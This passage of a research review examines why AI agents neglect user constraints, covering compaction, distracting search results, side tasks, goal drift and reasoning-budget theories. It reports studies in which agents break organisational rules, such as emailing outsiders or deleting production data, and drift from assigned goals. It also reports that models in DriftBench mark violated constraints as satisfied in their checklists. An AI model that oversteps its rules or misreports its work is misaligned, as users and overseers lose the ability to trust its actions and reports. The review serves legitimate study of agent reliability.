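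The cloud tools raised the share of trials with a broken rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini and 7.3 for Llama. Gamage estimates that the meaning of the definitions accounted for 62 percent of the increase in Gemini and all of it in Llama, so length was not the main cause in either model. But both increases have standard errors of about 4 or 5 points, so his exact estimates are unreliable. He recorded compliance with each rule only for other models, including Mistral and Qwen, and we don't know whether the same finding applies to them.

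In the pooled results, failures became more common as the number of tokens rose. After Gamage controlled for token count, the number of turns made no clear difference. But the longest contexts often included the cloud tools, so the correlation between tokens and failures doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

The content of search results may therefore matter more to an agent than their length. Pages about hotels and restaurants are closely related to trip planning, as the cloud tools were to the software team's work. A budget ceiling also resembles a prohibition, because an agent can exceed it without leaving anything out of the plan, and so does a request for a slow pace, which asks the agent not to fill the day. These parallels are speculative, since Gamage tested only formatting rules and delivered them in a file instead of a user message.

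### When a summary leaves out the instruction

Compaction, in which the software summarises the conversation to free up context, can remove an instruction altogether. An agent that searches a lot fills its context sooner, so the software has to summarise earlier. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effects of compaction with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each test begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. The agent does harmless tasks until the software summarises the conversation. The user then asks for something that would break the rule, and a program checks the agent's tool call.

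None of the seven models broke the rule in any of 189 runs while it was still in the context. After one round of compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of runs. The rate was 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. When the models were never given the rule, they did what it forbids in 47 percent of runs, so compaction undid more than half of the rule's effect.

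The loss depended on the kind of rule. The table shows how much compaction raised the violation rate for each one.

| Rule | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Don't email anyone outside the company | 62 |
| Don't send status reports by email | 43 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Change databases only in an approved region | 33 |
| Don't delete production data | 14 |
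| Don't read a private access key | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Don't turn off security logging | 0 |

A model often follows the last four rules anyway because of its training. The first five are specific to one organisation, and a model cannot know them once they leave the context. A traveller's budget or diet is like these five, and the spending limit is almost the same as a budget ceiling.

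The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. In a smaller experiment with three models and the five organisational rules, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a stored memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. It had no effect when the rule was in the system message, which the software does not summarise. People usually state their budget in an ordinary message, where compaction raised violations the most.

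Chen's evidence that the missing text caused the violations is stronger than the evidence for dilution. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether 81 of the summaries kept the rule. Agents never broke the rule when working from the 18 summaries that kept it, but broke it 40 percent of the time when working from the 63 that had lost it. Chen also edited the summaries for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when he put it back. It also always followed the rule in a full context of 5,900 tokens, but that is too short to rule out dilution in much longer contexts.

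The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, agents running three models broke the rule in 7 to 13 percent of runs. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4, they broke it in 33 to 93 percent of runs, and the figure for GLM-5.1 itself was 53 percent. GLM-5.1 had seemed immune to the problem because it wrote good summaries, not because it followed rules better.

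Chen deliberately used short summaries, which make the problem look worse than longer ones would. When he lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. But long jobs can involve several rounds of compaction, and after four rounds the violation rate reached 78 percent. Compaction that discarded all but the most recent messages led to violations in 38 percent of runs, while a method that always keeps the oldest message led to none. Restating the rule after each summary also prevents the loss.

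Compaction is a plausible cause of the retrieval-reasoning trade-off that is unrelated to limited reasoning. It can't explain failures in short runs such as TravelPlanner's, where the whole context usually fits in the model's window, but it could matter a great deal for agents that work for hours.

### How often agents forget

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to count such failures. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks that involved using websites, running commands on a computer, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. They made the tasks progressively longer by adding steps or combining several tasks into one. The agents failed 1,995 of 3,132 runs, and a language model sorted the failures into seven categories:

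- **Environment:** something changes or a command fails, and the agent doesn't notice or can't cope.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it.
- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong steps or puts them in the wrong order.
- **History error accumulation:** the agent keeps building on an early mistake.
- **False assumption:** the agent relies on a guess that it should have checked.
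- **Memory limitation:** the agent can't keep or retrieve all the information it needs, for example because the context is full.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent stops applying an earlier instruction or fact, often one that is still in its context.

In one example of forgetting, an agent filters a shop's products to show only new ones, as the user asked. Many steps later, it puts a refurbished product in the basket, even though the instruction is still in its context.

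Wang and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting one of the dominant problems in long tasks, but their figures don't support this. They give no overall figure for forgetting alone, but subtracting the categories they do report leaves about 2.5 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and at most 4.4 percent of Claude's for forgetting and false assumptions combined. Planning errors made up 64.9 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5 percent of Claude's. Memory limitations accounted for 18.3 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2 percent of Claude's, so losing information altogether seems to have been a much bigger problem for the weaker model.

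These shares are rough. In a chart in the same paper, forgetting, false assumptions and memory limitations together account for 27.5 percent of all failures, but the figures for the two models imply about 15 percent. Some forgetting may also be hidden in other categories. Wang and colleagues labeled their published examples using a rule that checks for a violated explicit constraint before it checks for forgetting, so an agent that forgot a budget could count as having misunderstood the instruction. They compared the judging model's labels with a person's on 40 failed runs and found close agreement, but at these rates only one or two of those runs would involve forgetting.

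## Distraction: irrelevant findings, side tasks and the agent's own earlier steps

Searching can distract an agent in three ways. It fills the context with text that may be irrelevant or wrong, it gives the agent a second task besides the user's, and it leaves a record of earlier steps that the agent may keep copying. Researchers have mostly studied these effects one at a time, often in experiments that involve no searching.

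### Irrelevant and misleading text

Early experiments used school mathematics. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems that OpenAI's models could solve and added an irrelevant sentence to each. A question about Jessica's age, for example, gained a sentence about the age of Claire's father. The models answered correctly with every added sentence on at most 18 percent of the problems they had solved before. This figure makes the models look worse than they were, because each problem had many versions and one wrong answer counted as failing the problem. Models did better when told they could ignore irrelevant information.

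Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that irrelevant text can disturb both a model's choice of steps and its arithmetic. But text that doesn't contain the answer can also help if it is on a related subject. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with words such as "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" when the prompt first stated that Russia's main language is Russian.

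Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on 11 existing benchmarks with distracting text in the prompt. On one benchmark, in which an agent uses tools to serve a shop's customers, the models averaged 55 percent with a clean prompt, 44 percent with a random document added, 34 percent with an unrelated chat and 21 percent with invented text that looked relevant. Across all 11 benchmarks, the researchers report drops of up to 80 percent, but they use a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down. With an ordinary average, the largest of these drops is about 45 percent.

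Lee and colleagues also compared plain models with agents that could use tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean prompts but worse on prompts with distracting text. The suggested reason is that agents rely too readily on what they read and carry early mistakes into later steps. But the distracting text was in the prompt from the start, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent finds such text through its own search.

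*DRNOISE* (2026) tests that case. Each of its 100 questions has one right answer, which an agent can work out by combining records such as certificates and delivery logs. No single record states the answer. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking page that states a wrong answer outright, and leave the rest of the collection unchanged. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of four models answered correctly.

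| Model | Without the false page | With the false page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also supplied all the records directly and compared the results with a single run in which it had to search.

| GPT-5.4 | Agent searches | Records supplied | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|
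| Without the false page | 81 | 100 | 19 |
| With the false page | 12 | 91 | 79 |

The false page quadrupled the search gap, probably in part because the agent stopped searching too early. With the false page present, the agent averaged 4.5 searches per question, down from 7.1, and found a complete set of records for 16 questions, down from 45. This is almost the reverse of the trade-off hypothesis, in which an agent does worse because it has searched so much.

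GPT-5.4 also seems to have made poor use of the records it did find. *DRNOISE* separates finding evidence from using it with the formula

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

where *d* is the chance that the agent gives the false answer and *r* is the chance that it finds evidence against that answer before it stops. *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that it gives the false answer without such evidence, and *δ*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that it does so despite having it. When the researchers supplied all the records along with the false page, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer to 8 of the 100 questions, so *δ*<sub>1</sub> was 8 percent. When it searched, it gave the false answer to at least 10 of the 16 questions for which it had found a complete set of records.

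That seems to fit the trade-off hypothesis, since the model had enough information but used it less well after searching. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the search tool returned only excerpts of up to 512 tokens, while the supplied records included two separate ways to work out each answer. Sixteen questions is also a very small sample.

Telling the agent to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 percent, and telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67 percent. Checking is extra work, so an agent that had run out of capacity to reason probably wouldn't have improved this much.

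*DRNOISE* scores an agent's answers, not whether it follows user constraints, but the two can overlap. One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent that trusts the false page names a supplier that doesn't meet these conditions, even if it remembers them. An agent booking travel could similarly break a request for a quiet hotel by believing a misleading review. Tools can also mislead an agent. GPT-4.1, for example, found a tool for posting in a channel and used it instead of sending a direct message.

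### A second task in the same response

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether a second task makes a model neglect a formatting rule. Psychologists call remembering to do something later "prospective memory", and Mittal looked for a similar effect in language models. Each of 90 prompts contained a writing task and a rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added another task, and a program checked whether the response still followed the rule. The table shows how often responses did so.

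| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

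Adding a task always lowered compliance, by 1 to 20 points, but a larger task didn't always lower it more. DeepSeek and Llama followed the rules more often with three maths problems than with one.

The effect depended heavily on the rule. When one maths problem was added, DeepSeek's compliance with rules about how to end the response fell by 50 percentage points, as did Llama's compliance with rules to write the whole response in JSON, a data format. Compliance with bans on commas and on particular words fell by at most 11 points. Each kind of rule had only six prompts, so a 50-point drop amounts to three prompts.

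Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition at every token, but has to recall an instruction about how to end its response hundreds of tokens after reading it. By then, the added task may dominate the model's internal state. Mittal didn't measure internal states, so this explanation is a guess.

A simpler explanation is that the models didn't know how much of the response a rule covered. In one test, o4-mini had to write a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and had no words after it, and then summarise a news article. It finished the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath, as many people would have, but the program counted this as a failure. Mittal examined 187 failures in which the model completed the added task correctly, and in about 90 percent of them it had followed the rule in one part of the response but not throughout. Rules about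 endings are especially prone to this problem because an added task moves the end of the response. Adding a maths problem is less likely to break a rule that bans a word, because the model has little reason to use that word in its solution.

Mittal also tried a prompt that labelled the rule as important and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent. But this prompt left out the original writing task, so the model had only one task to apply the rule to, and the reminder may explain only part of the increase.

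Prompts with several rules were harder. When given five rules, o4-mini followed all of them in 55 percent of responses without any maths problems and in 32.5 percent with three. Llama's rate fell from 95 to 75 percent, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65 percent. Each figure comes from about 20 responses.

A formatting rule can also make a model worse at the task itself. Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy in maths fell from 93 percent on single problems without a rule to 27 percent on sets of three problems with a rule. That drop also includes the effect of solving more problems at once. On single problems, adding a rule lowered accuracy from 93.3 to 85.9 percent. On sets of five problems with a rule, accuracy was 53.7 percent, about twice as high as on sets of three, which is hard to explain if the rule was using up the model's capacity to reason. Mittal didn't test sets of three or five problems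 without a rule.

These results are only loosely relevant to agents that search, because an agent usually finishes searching before it writes the plan, whereas Mittal's models had to complete two tasks in one response.

### Why prohibitions held in one test and failed in another

Mittal's finding on prohibitions seems to contradict Gamage, who reported that prohibitions weaken over long agent conversations while requirements persist. Much of the difference comes from the rules each tested. Mittal's prohibitions covered commas and particular words. Gamage's ban on a word also held up, but the ban on bullet points did not.

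The models Mittal tested also broke rules about bullet points. When Mittal added a maths problem, DeepSeek's compliance with rules requiring an exact number of bullets fell by 44 points. In one example, o4-mini wrote the three bullets requested, then added four more to show its arithmetic. Models often list the steps of an explanation, so they seem likely to break a rule that conflicts with this habit, whether it prohibits something or requires it.

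Another difference between the two tests is that Gamage's models could copy their own earlier replies, whereas Mittal's wrote a single response. But having earlier replies to copy didn't always help. Qwen 3.5 often left out the marker that had to end each report, so rules about endings may be difficult for some models in both tests.

### Copying earlier steps

An agent may treat its own earlier actions as a pattern to continue. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which an agent manages a fictional investment fund. The agent is instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the stocks that serve one goal work against the other. News stories and emails then push the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. All four models tested drifted from their assigned goal to some degree,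 though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the context got longer.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the test on newer models. They measured drift at each step *t* as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

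where *B*<sub>goal</sub> is the money in stocks that serve the agent's goal, *B*<sub>other</sub> is the money in stocks that work against it and *B*<sub>total</sub> is the total budget. The score is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones.

When the only pressure came from news and emails, the newer models drifted from their goal little or not at all over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, generally further from the goal. With their reasoning modes on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

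The models that continued the drift had read a transcript of the earlier work but had not done it themselves, so the harm came from the transcript.

Some of the measured drift came from the investments the new model inherited. It had to sell GPT-4o-mini's stocks to reach a score of zero, and it might not have realised this. GPT-5-mini struggled until the instructions specified that the available budget included stocks the fund already held. In a version where the goal changed partway through, many models spent new money on the right stocks but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues used a single GPT-4o-mini run as the starting point for the main takeover test, and a different run might have been easier or harder to recover from.

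The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under similar pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task made the goal easier to follow. Mistakes may also be easier to undo, since the agent only has to reorder the queue.

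Another experiment tested whether agents copy their own earlier steps. Each model pursued profits for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote its standing instructions to require lower emissions. The edit was the only sign that the goal had changed. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched with its reasoning mode on, but it consistently failed to switch with the mode off, as did Qwen3-235B. A search agent's earlier steps rarely contradict the user's request so completely. A closer parallel would be an agent that has shortlisted several expensive hotels and keeps looking for similar ones.

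### Knowing a requirement and breaking it

A model can correctly state a goal or a constraint and still fail to follow it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured this for constraints with a benchmark called DriftBench. A model reads a research brief with five to eight firm constraints, such as limits on resources, and writes a proposal. Over six turns, the user asks for changes such as more novelty or an extra component. After each of the first five turns, the testers copy the conversation and ask the model to restate the constraints in the copy, so that the question doesn't affect the original.

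Kruthof analysed 2,116 runs with seven models. The last restatement of the constraints in each run was 97.3 percent accurate on average, and low scores occurred because a length limit had cut off the model's answer. Yet many proposals broke or stretched at least one constraint that the model could restate. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9 percent of GPT-5.4's runs under pressure and 93.4 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 42.1 to 98.7 percent across models.

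These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because a run counts as a failure if it even slightly stretches a single constraint. Llama failed 15.2 percent of individual constraints, and the other models failed between 2.6 and 7.6 percent. Even so, human raters found an outright violation in 36.6 percent of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7 percent of those written in a single turn.

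The models rarely reported breaking a constraint. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which five commercial models had broken one. In 229 of them, the model's final checklist included the constraint. Of those entries, 223 marked it as satisfied and none reported a violation.

This is good evidence that the models hadn't lost the constraints, but not that the constraints influenced the proposal, because the brief was still in the context and a model could copy it out when asked. Some departures may also have been attempts to follow the user's latest request, since adding a component can easily take a project over its limits.

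Here too, models broke or stretched only 2.5 percent of prohibitions, compared with 19.8 percent of limits on resources, such as a travel budget. Resource limits may fail more often because a model has to add up the whole plan to check a budget, while it can check most prohibitions by looking at one part of the plan.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found a similar gap in ordinary conversations. They gave seven models a lasting constraint, continued the conversation for up to 12 turns and then checked whether the next answer satisfied both the constraint and the user's latest question. The models failed 79 of 875 checks. In 70 of those failures (88.6 percent), the model could still state the constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, but models could still state the constraint in 84.4 percent of the rest. Some of the 70 answers may have followed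 the constraint and failed only because they answered the question badly.

The average success rate fell only slightly as conversations grew longer, from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12. In a smaller test with 50 turns, six models could restate every numerical constraint but obeyed them only 79.2 percent of the time. All five failures involved counting something in the response itself, which models can get wrong even when they have just read the rule.

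Neither test involved searching, so the gap between reciting a constraint and obeying it can occur without a search. It can also occur in an agent that searches, as in the run by Wu and colleagues where the agent said it had covered all four cuisines but left out the Chinese restaurant. To test whether searching widens the gap, researchers could ask a copy of an agent to list the user's requirements just before the agent writes its plan, once after a search and once with the facts supplied. An incomplete list would suggest that compaction or something else had removed a requirement. If the list was complete and the plan still broke a requirement, restoring lost text wouldn't solve the problem.

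## Competition for a shared reasoning budget

An agent can have all the user's requirements in its context and still fail to apply them because it doesn't reason about them enough. The explanation most closely tied to the trade-off hypothesis is that searching and planning draw on the same limited supply of reasoning, so an agent that uses more of it to find facts has less left for the user's wishes. VeriTrip gives one version of this explanation, claiming that checking facts leaves agents with "insufficient capacity". Researchers call this supply a budget, a capacity or a bandwidth, and they use these words for at least three different ideas.

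### Three meanings of "budget"

The most literal meaning is a hard limit on tokens or steps. If an agent may use *B* tokens in all, then

$$T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{plan}} \le B$$

and every token it spends on searching leaves one fewer for the plan. Such a limit affects only the runs that come close to it.

A reasoning budget can also be a habit learned in training. A model may write less reasoning when it has tools, even when it has plenty of tokens left.

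In its loosest sense, a "reasoning budget" is an analogy with human working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. On this view, a model can handle only so many connected pieces of information at a time, however long its context window.

These ideas make different predictions about what would help an agent follow the user's requirements.

| Meaning of "budget" | Raise the limit | Raise reasoning effort | Make searching easier |
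|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on tokens or steps | Helps runs that had reached the limit | Hurts if it uses up the limit sooner, helps if it saves steps | Helps, because more of the limit remains for planning |
| Habit of reasoning less with tools | No effect | Helps, if the missing reasoning mattered | Little effect while the tools remain available |
| Analogy with working memory | No effect | Could go either way, since notes can organise a problem or add clutter | Helps only if it leaves less text, or clearer text, to plan from |

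The bottom right cell follows because a language model doesn't tire, so easier searching can help only by changing the text in its context.

### Running out of steps or giving up early

Hard limits stop some agents, such as the Nemotron model that often used up all its searches without answering. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell such failures from those of an agent that gives up. The benchmark gives an agent 28 tools with meaningless names, and the agent has to work out what each one does by trial and error while completing five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions per task. In the "drift" version, the testers reassign the names of seven tools between one task and the next.

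They ran two models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Under drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five tasks in 10 percent of runs at low effort and 90 percent at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 60 to 100 percent. Each figure comes from 20 runs. At low effort, Gemini quit before reaching the 100-action limit in all 18 of its failed runs, so a higher limit wouldn't have helped. Sonnet reached the limit in all eight of its failed runs, and a higher one might have let it complete the tasks in some of them.

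Sonnet searched more efficiently when it reasoned more, although competition for a shared budget should have left less for the search. Its calls to tools it had already tried fell from about 164 per run at low effort to 132 at high effort, and the tokens it wrote per solved task fell from 13,274 to 11,652. Gemini wrote about 3,300 tokens per solved task at both levels, but it solved four times as many tasks at high effort, so it wrote about four times as much in total. At low effort, it stopped with most of its permitted actions unused, which looks much more like a tendency to stop early than a lack of budget.

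Toh and colleagues interpret the same results less favorably, concluding that extra reasoning only produces more brute-force searching because neither model found the efficient way to recover from drift. The seven reassigned names form a single loop, so an agent that remembers what each name used to do can trace a missing tool in at most six extra calls. On average this should take 4.25 extra actions per task, but at high effort Gemini used about 24 and Sonnet about 32. This is a fair criticism of the models' strategy, but it isn't evidence that reasoning and searching interfered with each other.

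The benchmark also tests a tighter limit, giving the agent only ten actions to finish certain tasks once it triggers a countdown. Without drift, this cut the completion rate from 100 to 70 percent for Sonnet and from 100 to 80 percent for Gemini. So a hard limit lowers completion when it is tight enough. But *ScrambleToolBench* scores only whether the agent submits the right answer, and its tasks contain no preferences for an agent to neglect.

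The closest result on user requirements comes from DEEPPLANNING, where Claude Opus 4.5 met them more often with its reasoning mode on. Even GPT-5.2 used just over half of its permitted calls on average in that test, so running out of calls is unlikely to explain many of the requirements it failed to meet.

### Reasoning less when tools are available

The best measurements of how much tools reduce a model's reasoning come from questions about images. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on 11,572 such questions from six benchmarks, once without tools and once with a search engine, a web page reader and a Python interpreter. With tools, the model wrote 60.5 to 89.8 percent less reasoning per turn, depending on the benchmark.

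Part of that fall occurs because a model with tools can spread the same amount of reasoning over several turns, whereas a model without tools does it all in one. Total reasoning is therefore a better measure. With tools, it fell by 31.3 to 65.2 percent on five benchmarks and rose by 8.6 percent on the sixth. Across all the questions, the average dropped from 4,915 reasoning tokens to 3,023.

If searching drew on a fixed reasoning budget, it would take a share of the total, but the total would stay about the same. Instead, the model wrote about 1,900 fewer tokens of reasoning with tools than without them. The count excludes the text of the tool calls, which may account for some of the difference.

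The model was still more accurate with tools on all six benchmarks, and its accuracy over all the questions rose from 57.8 to 60.1 percent. It answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly without tools but incorrectly with them, so about 12 percent must have changed from wrong to right. Some answers would also change between two identical runs, and we would need to know how many before we could attribute all of the 9.7 percent to the tools. In one case, the model had to find the area on a geological map where miners used longwall extraction. Without tools, it read the map correctly. With tools, it made five searches, learned that fireclay occurs alongside coal and that miners often extract coal by longwall, and wrongly picked the fireclay area. The search results seem to have led it away from the map, which is closer to distraction than to a lack of reasoning.

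Pan and colleagues say they haven't shown that shorter reasoning causes wrong answers, and their attempts to restore the missing reasoning suggest that it often doesn't. The table shows the model's accuracy on three benchmarks when it had tools and was encouraged to reason more.

| Condition | MSEarth-MCQ | VisualSimpleQA | WorldVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 68.4% | 65.6% | 36.3% |
| Optional scratchpad for thoughts | 69.3% | 61.5% | 26.6% |
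| Instruction to reason more | 68.6% | 64.4% | 30.7% |
| Forced reasoning after every three steps | 68.5% | 62.5% | 34.1% |
| ReVision | 71.2% | 73.1% | 40.9% |

The three simple methods helped slightly on one benchmark and did harm on the other two. ReVision instead lets the model call a second copy of itself, which has no tools, to look at the image again together with everything found so far. This raised accuracy on all six benchmarks with only 5 percent more reasoning in total. With another model, Kimi-K2.5, ReVision raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points on three benchmarks, while the model wrote fewer reasoning tokens than with tools alone. So the amount of reasoning doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Going back to the original image helped more, and the equivalent for a travel agent would be going back to the user's request.

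Tools can change a model's behaviour even when it doesn't use them. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests models on the same questions with and without a related tool, which is unnecessary because they can answer the questions unaided. Across six models, the answer rate fell from 98.2 percent to 63.5 percent when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent but called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials, so most of its drop can't come from tool calls using up its capacity. Adding one sentence to the instructions about when the tool applied raised the rate by up to 45.6 points, but also led to less tool use where a tool was needed. One sentence wouldn't remove a capacity limit, so the drop may come from a habit instead.

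This habit may not be specific to tools, however. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that reasoning models wrote up to 74 percent less about a problem when it came with long irrelevant text, followed unrelated questions in a conversation or formed part of a larger task. The models also double-checked their work less. An agent that searches is in all three situations at once, because its context contains irrelevant text and many earlier turns, and it is working on a subtask. When Rodionov and colleagues forced models to check their work more, how much this helped depended partly on whether the extra text was still there. Shortening the context might therefore help more than telling the model to think harder.

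Tool use can change how a model reasons as well as how much. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compares models' solutions to mathematics problems with and without a tool for running code. With the tool, the models made fewer errors in arithmetic and algebra but more logical errors and unjustified assumptions, and fewer of their solutions were error-free. The exact rates depend on GPT-5's grading. A travel-planning agent with the same pattern of errors might add up prices correctly but assume without checking that a hotel is quiet.

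These four studies show that access to tools, or a crowded context, can make models reason less or less carefully. None of them scores whether models follow user constraints, and nobody has measured whether the reasoning that disappears is the part about the user's wishes.

### The "tool tax"

Researchers also describe the overhead of using tools as a tax. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eigen-Agent* that each search makes a model suspend its reasoning, write a query, read the results and then resume. They measured the effect on 149 difficult biology and chemistry problems, using a system in which several copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 propose, correct and rank solutions. Giving the system a database of scientific papers to search raised the number of steps from 43.4 to 94.8.

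They also built an alternative that searches automatically. A monitoring program scans the model's reasoning as it is generated, looks for signs of missing knowledge and inserts relevant passages, so the model never has to stop and make a tool call. This is one of the few tests of what happens when searching becomes easier.

| System | Accuracy | Steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no paper database | 25.3% | 43.4 | 483.6 |
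| Basic, searches papers with tool calls | 41.4% | 94.8 | 470.6 |
| Basic, automatic search | 40.3% | 53.1 | 229.5 |
| Full, automatic search | 48.3% | 53.4 | 218.9 |
| Full, automatic search removed | 48.5% | 95.3 | 461.3 |

In the second row, the number of steps more than doubled but total tokens hardly changed, so tokens per step fell from about 11,000 to about 5,000. We would expect this if searching and reasoning shared a fixed supply of tokens. But accuracy rose by 16 points, so if searching did take tokens away from reasoning, the benefit of the papers outweighed the loss.

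Automatic search then halved both the steps and the tokens without improving accuracy. If the interruptions had been damaging the model's reasoning, removing them should have raised the score, but the basic system lost about a point and the full system's score was almost the same either way. With 149 problems, the standard error of each score is about 4 points, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The tax in this study is mainly time and money. Tang and colleagues print one example of the kind of failure the hypothesis describes, in which the model looked up the right formula and then failed to apply it to the original problem, but one example doesn't show how common this is.

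Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, use a similar phrase, "tool-use tax", for a loss of performance. They separate the loss from formatting the prompt for tools, the loss from following the rules for making a call, and the gain from running the tool. When a problem contained misleading text, the gain was often smaller than the loss from the calling rules. Some of the harm attributed to searching may therefore come from having to write requests in a fixed format, which would affect easy and hard searches equally.

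### The analogy with working memory

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, state the capacity view most explicitly. They suppose that each model $\mathcal{M}$ has a fixed bandwidth *B*, that each stage of a task imposes a load *L*, and that

$$\text{failure} \iff \sum L_{\text{stage}} > B(\mathcal{M})$$

The stages include understanding the environment, planning and choosing an action. A test of the idea compared two ways of telling an agent what it can do: a complete list of possible actions, such as "move apple to desk", and a short list of templates that the agent has to fill in, such as "move [object] to [object]". In a simulated household with about 35 possible actions, agents scored 33.4 points higher with the complete list, on average across 16 models. In a simulated science laboratory with about 500, they scored 8.1 points higher with the templates.

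Xu and colleagues then padded the household tasks' list of about 32 valid actions with invalid ones until it had 1,024 entries. Success fell steadily as the list grew. They attribute this to a heavier load, but a longer list also dilutes attention and adds distracting text, and either could lower success even if the agents have no fixed capacity. Padding the prompt with the same amount of blank text would show how much of the drop comes from length alone. The agents also searched no more when the list was longer, so the experiment can't show that searching takes capacity away from planning.

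The formula is hard to test because the study measures neither bandwidth (*B*) nor load (*L*). Any failure can be explained by saying that load exceeded bandwidth, and any improvement from training by saying that load fell. The study also doesn't consistently treat bandwidth as fixed, since its discussion of reasoning models suggests that deeper reasoning could expand it. Xu and colleagues call the framework a qualitative lens and say that it doesn't measure a model's capacity. It is reasonable as a lens, and their advice to replace very long lists with templates may be useful whatever causes the failures.

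Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, tried to measure load with attention entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its attention:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \log a_i$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the share of attention on token *i*, out of *N* tokens. *H* is zero if all the attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum, log *N*, if every token gets the same share. When the small model Mistral 7B was given arithmetic problems at four levels of difficulty, its entropy, averaged over all attention heads, rose from 4.44 on the easiest level to 6.10 on the hardest.

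This shows that attention was more spread out on harder problems, but not that the model was under more load. A harder problem may have more numbers that matter, in which case the model should attend to more of them. The results also don't identify a threshold above which the model starts to fail, though a limited capacity should produce one. We could call entropy a measure of load only if it predicted failures better than difficulty alone does, ideally in several models and on several kinds of task.

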